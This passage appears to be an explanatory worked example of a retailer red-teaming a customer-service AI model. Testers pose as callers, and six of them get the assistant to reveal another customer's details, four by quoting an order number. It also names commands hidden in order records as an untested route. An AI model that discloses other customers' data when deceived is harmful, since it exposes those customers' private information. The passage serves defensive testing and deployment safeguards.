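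To decide how much weight to give the 1% forecast, the retailer looks at 20 attacks from an earlier pilot with the same configuration. The assistant's forecasts typically missed by 7 points, while using the pilot's average rate as the forecast would have missed by 8. The assistant did only slightly better, but the retailer generously gives its forecast the weight of 10 trials.

Testers then pose as 100 callers with different stories, and each caller has ten conversations with the assistant. Six callers obtain another customer's details, four of them by quoting an order number. Combining the forecast with these results gives an estimate of 5.5%. The real tests alone give an upper bound of about 11.5%, so the assistant fails. A retailer that had counted the forecast as 1,000 trials would have estimated 1.5% and might have launched the assistant.

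The retailer removes the order-number exception from the instructions. It also limits the lookup tool to the records of the account the caller has logged in to, which protects other customers even if a caller fools the assistant. Because this is a new configuration, the retailer gives the assistant's next forecast no weight. Testers make another 100 attempts, with new stories as well as the ones that worked before, and none succeeds. The upper bound is now about 3%, so the assistant passes. The testers also confirm that it still helps honest customers.

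The test did not cover commands hidden in order records, so the retailer launches the assistant without access to the delivery notes that customers type in. Staff take calls from people the assistant is unsure about, and a program compares every record the assistant opens with the caller's account. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the retailer keeps using the old one until the new one passes the same test.
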